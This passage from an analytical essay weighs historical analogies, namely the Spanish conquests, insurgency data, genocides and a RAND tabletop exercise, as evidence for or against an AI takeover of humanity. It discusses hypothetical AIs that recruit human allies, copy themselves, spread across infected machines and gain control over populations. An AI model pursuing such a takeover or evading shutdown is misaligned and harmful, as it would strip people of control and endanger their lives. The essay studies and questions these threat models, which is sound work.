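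Adding those parties to Cortés and Pizarro would give two successes in eight to 14 attempts, a success rate of 14 to 25 per cent. But most of the failed parties never met an empire, so a researcher could reasonably leave them out, just as RAND left coups out of its insurgency data. The success rate therefore depends on which parties the researcher counts. The three conquests were also not independent, since they all took place within a few decades and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

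The causes of the Spanish victories are also hard to apply to an AI. Besides their weapons and tactics, the Spanish had help from native allies and from smallpox, which killed large numbers of people in both empires. An AI might find human allies, but we can't tell from the Aztecs' enemies whether people in modern societies would join it on the same scale. Kokotajlo himself thinks an AI takeover would mostly not be military.

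Karnofsky makes a claim about what could happen, so he does not need a historical success rate. He also says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This is harder to defend as a general rule, because many insurgents have won with fewer people and less equipment than their opponents. A large enough advantage might still be decisive, particularly if the AIs could copy themselves and coordinate better than any human army. Showing that would require analyzing those abilities rather than comparing the two sides' numbers and resources.

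The RAND exercise provides even less evidence about who would win. Participants judged that a response might be nearly impossible, partly because the agents had already spread so widely, but the designers had written that spread into the scenario. The four runs therefore record reactions to one imagined situation and cannot show how likely it is. They are better evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis, including a plan for finding and shutting down infected machines.

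Another pessimistic argument draws on the history of genocide. In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND's extinction report, one contributor argues that whoever controls a population can do what they like with it, and that past genocides show how easy killing then becomes. These cases show that control can make mass killing possible, but not how likely an AI would be to gain control or to use it that way. Estimating that would also require counting the rulers who had similar control but did not exterminate their subjects, and asking whether their reasons, such as a need for workers and taxes, would apply to an AI.

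Ben Zweibelson, a military scholar, goes further and argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI. If he is right, the last premise of the optimistic argument is false, because what helped past insurgents win would not work against AGI. But anyone who agrees with him for the same reason, that AGI is too unlike any past enemy, cannot also cite the conquistadors as evidence that the AI would win.
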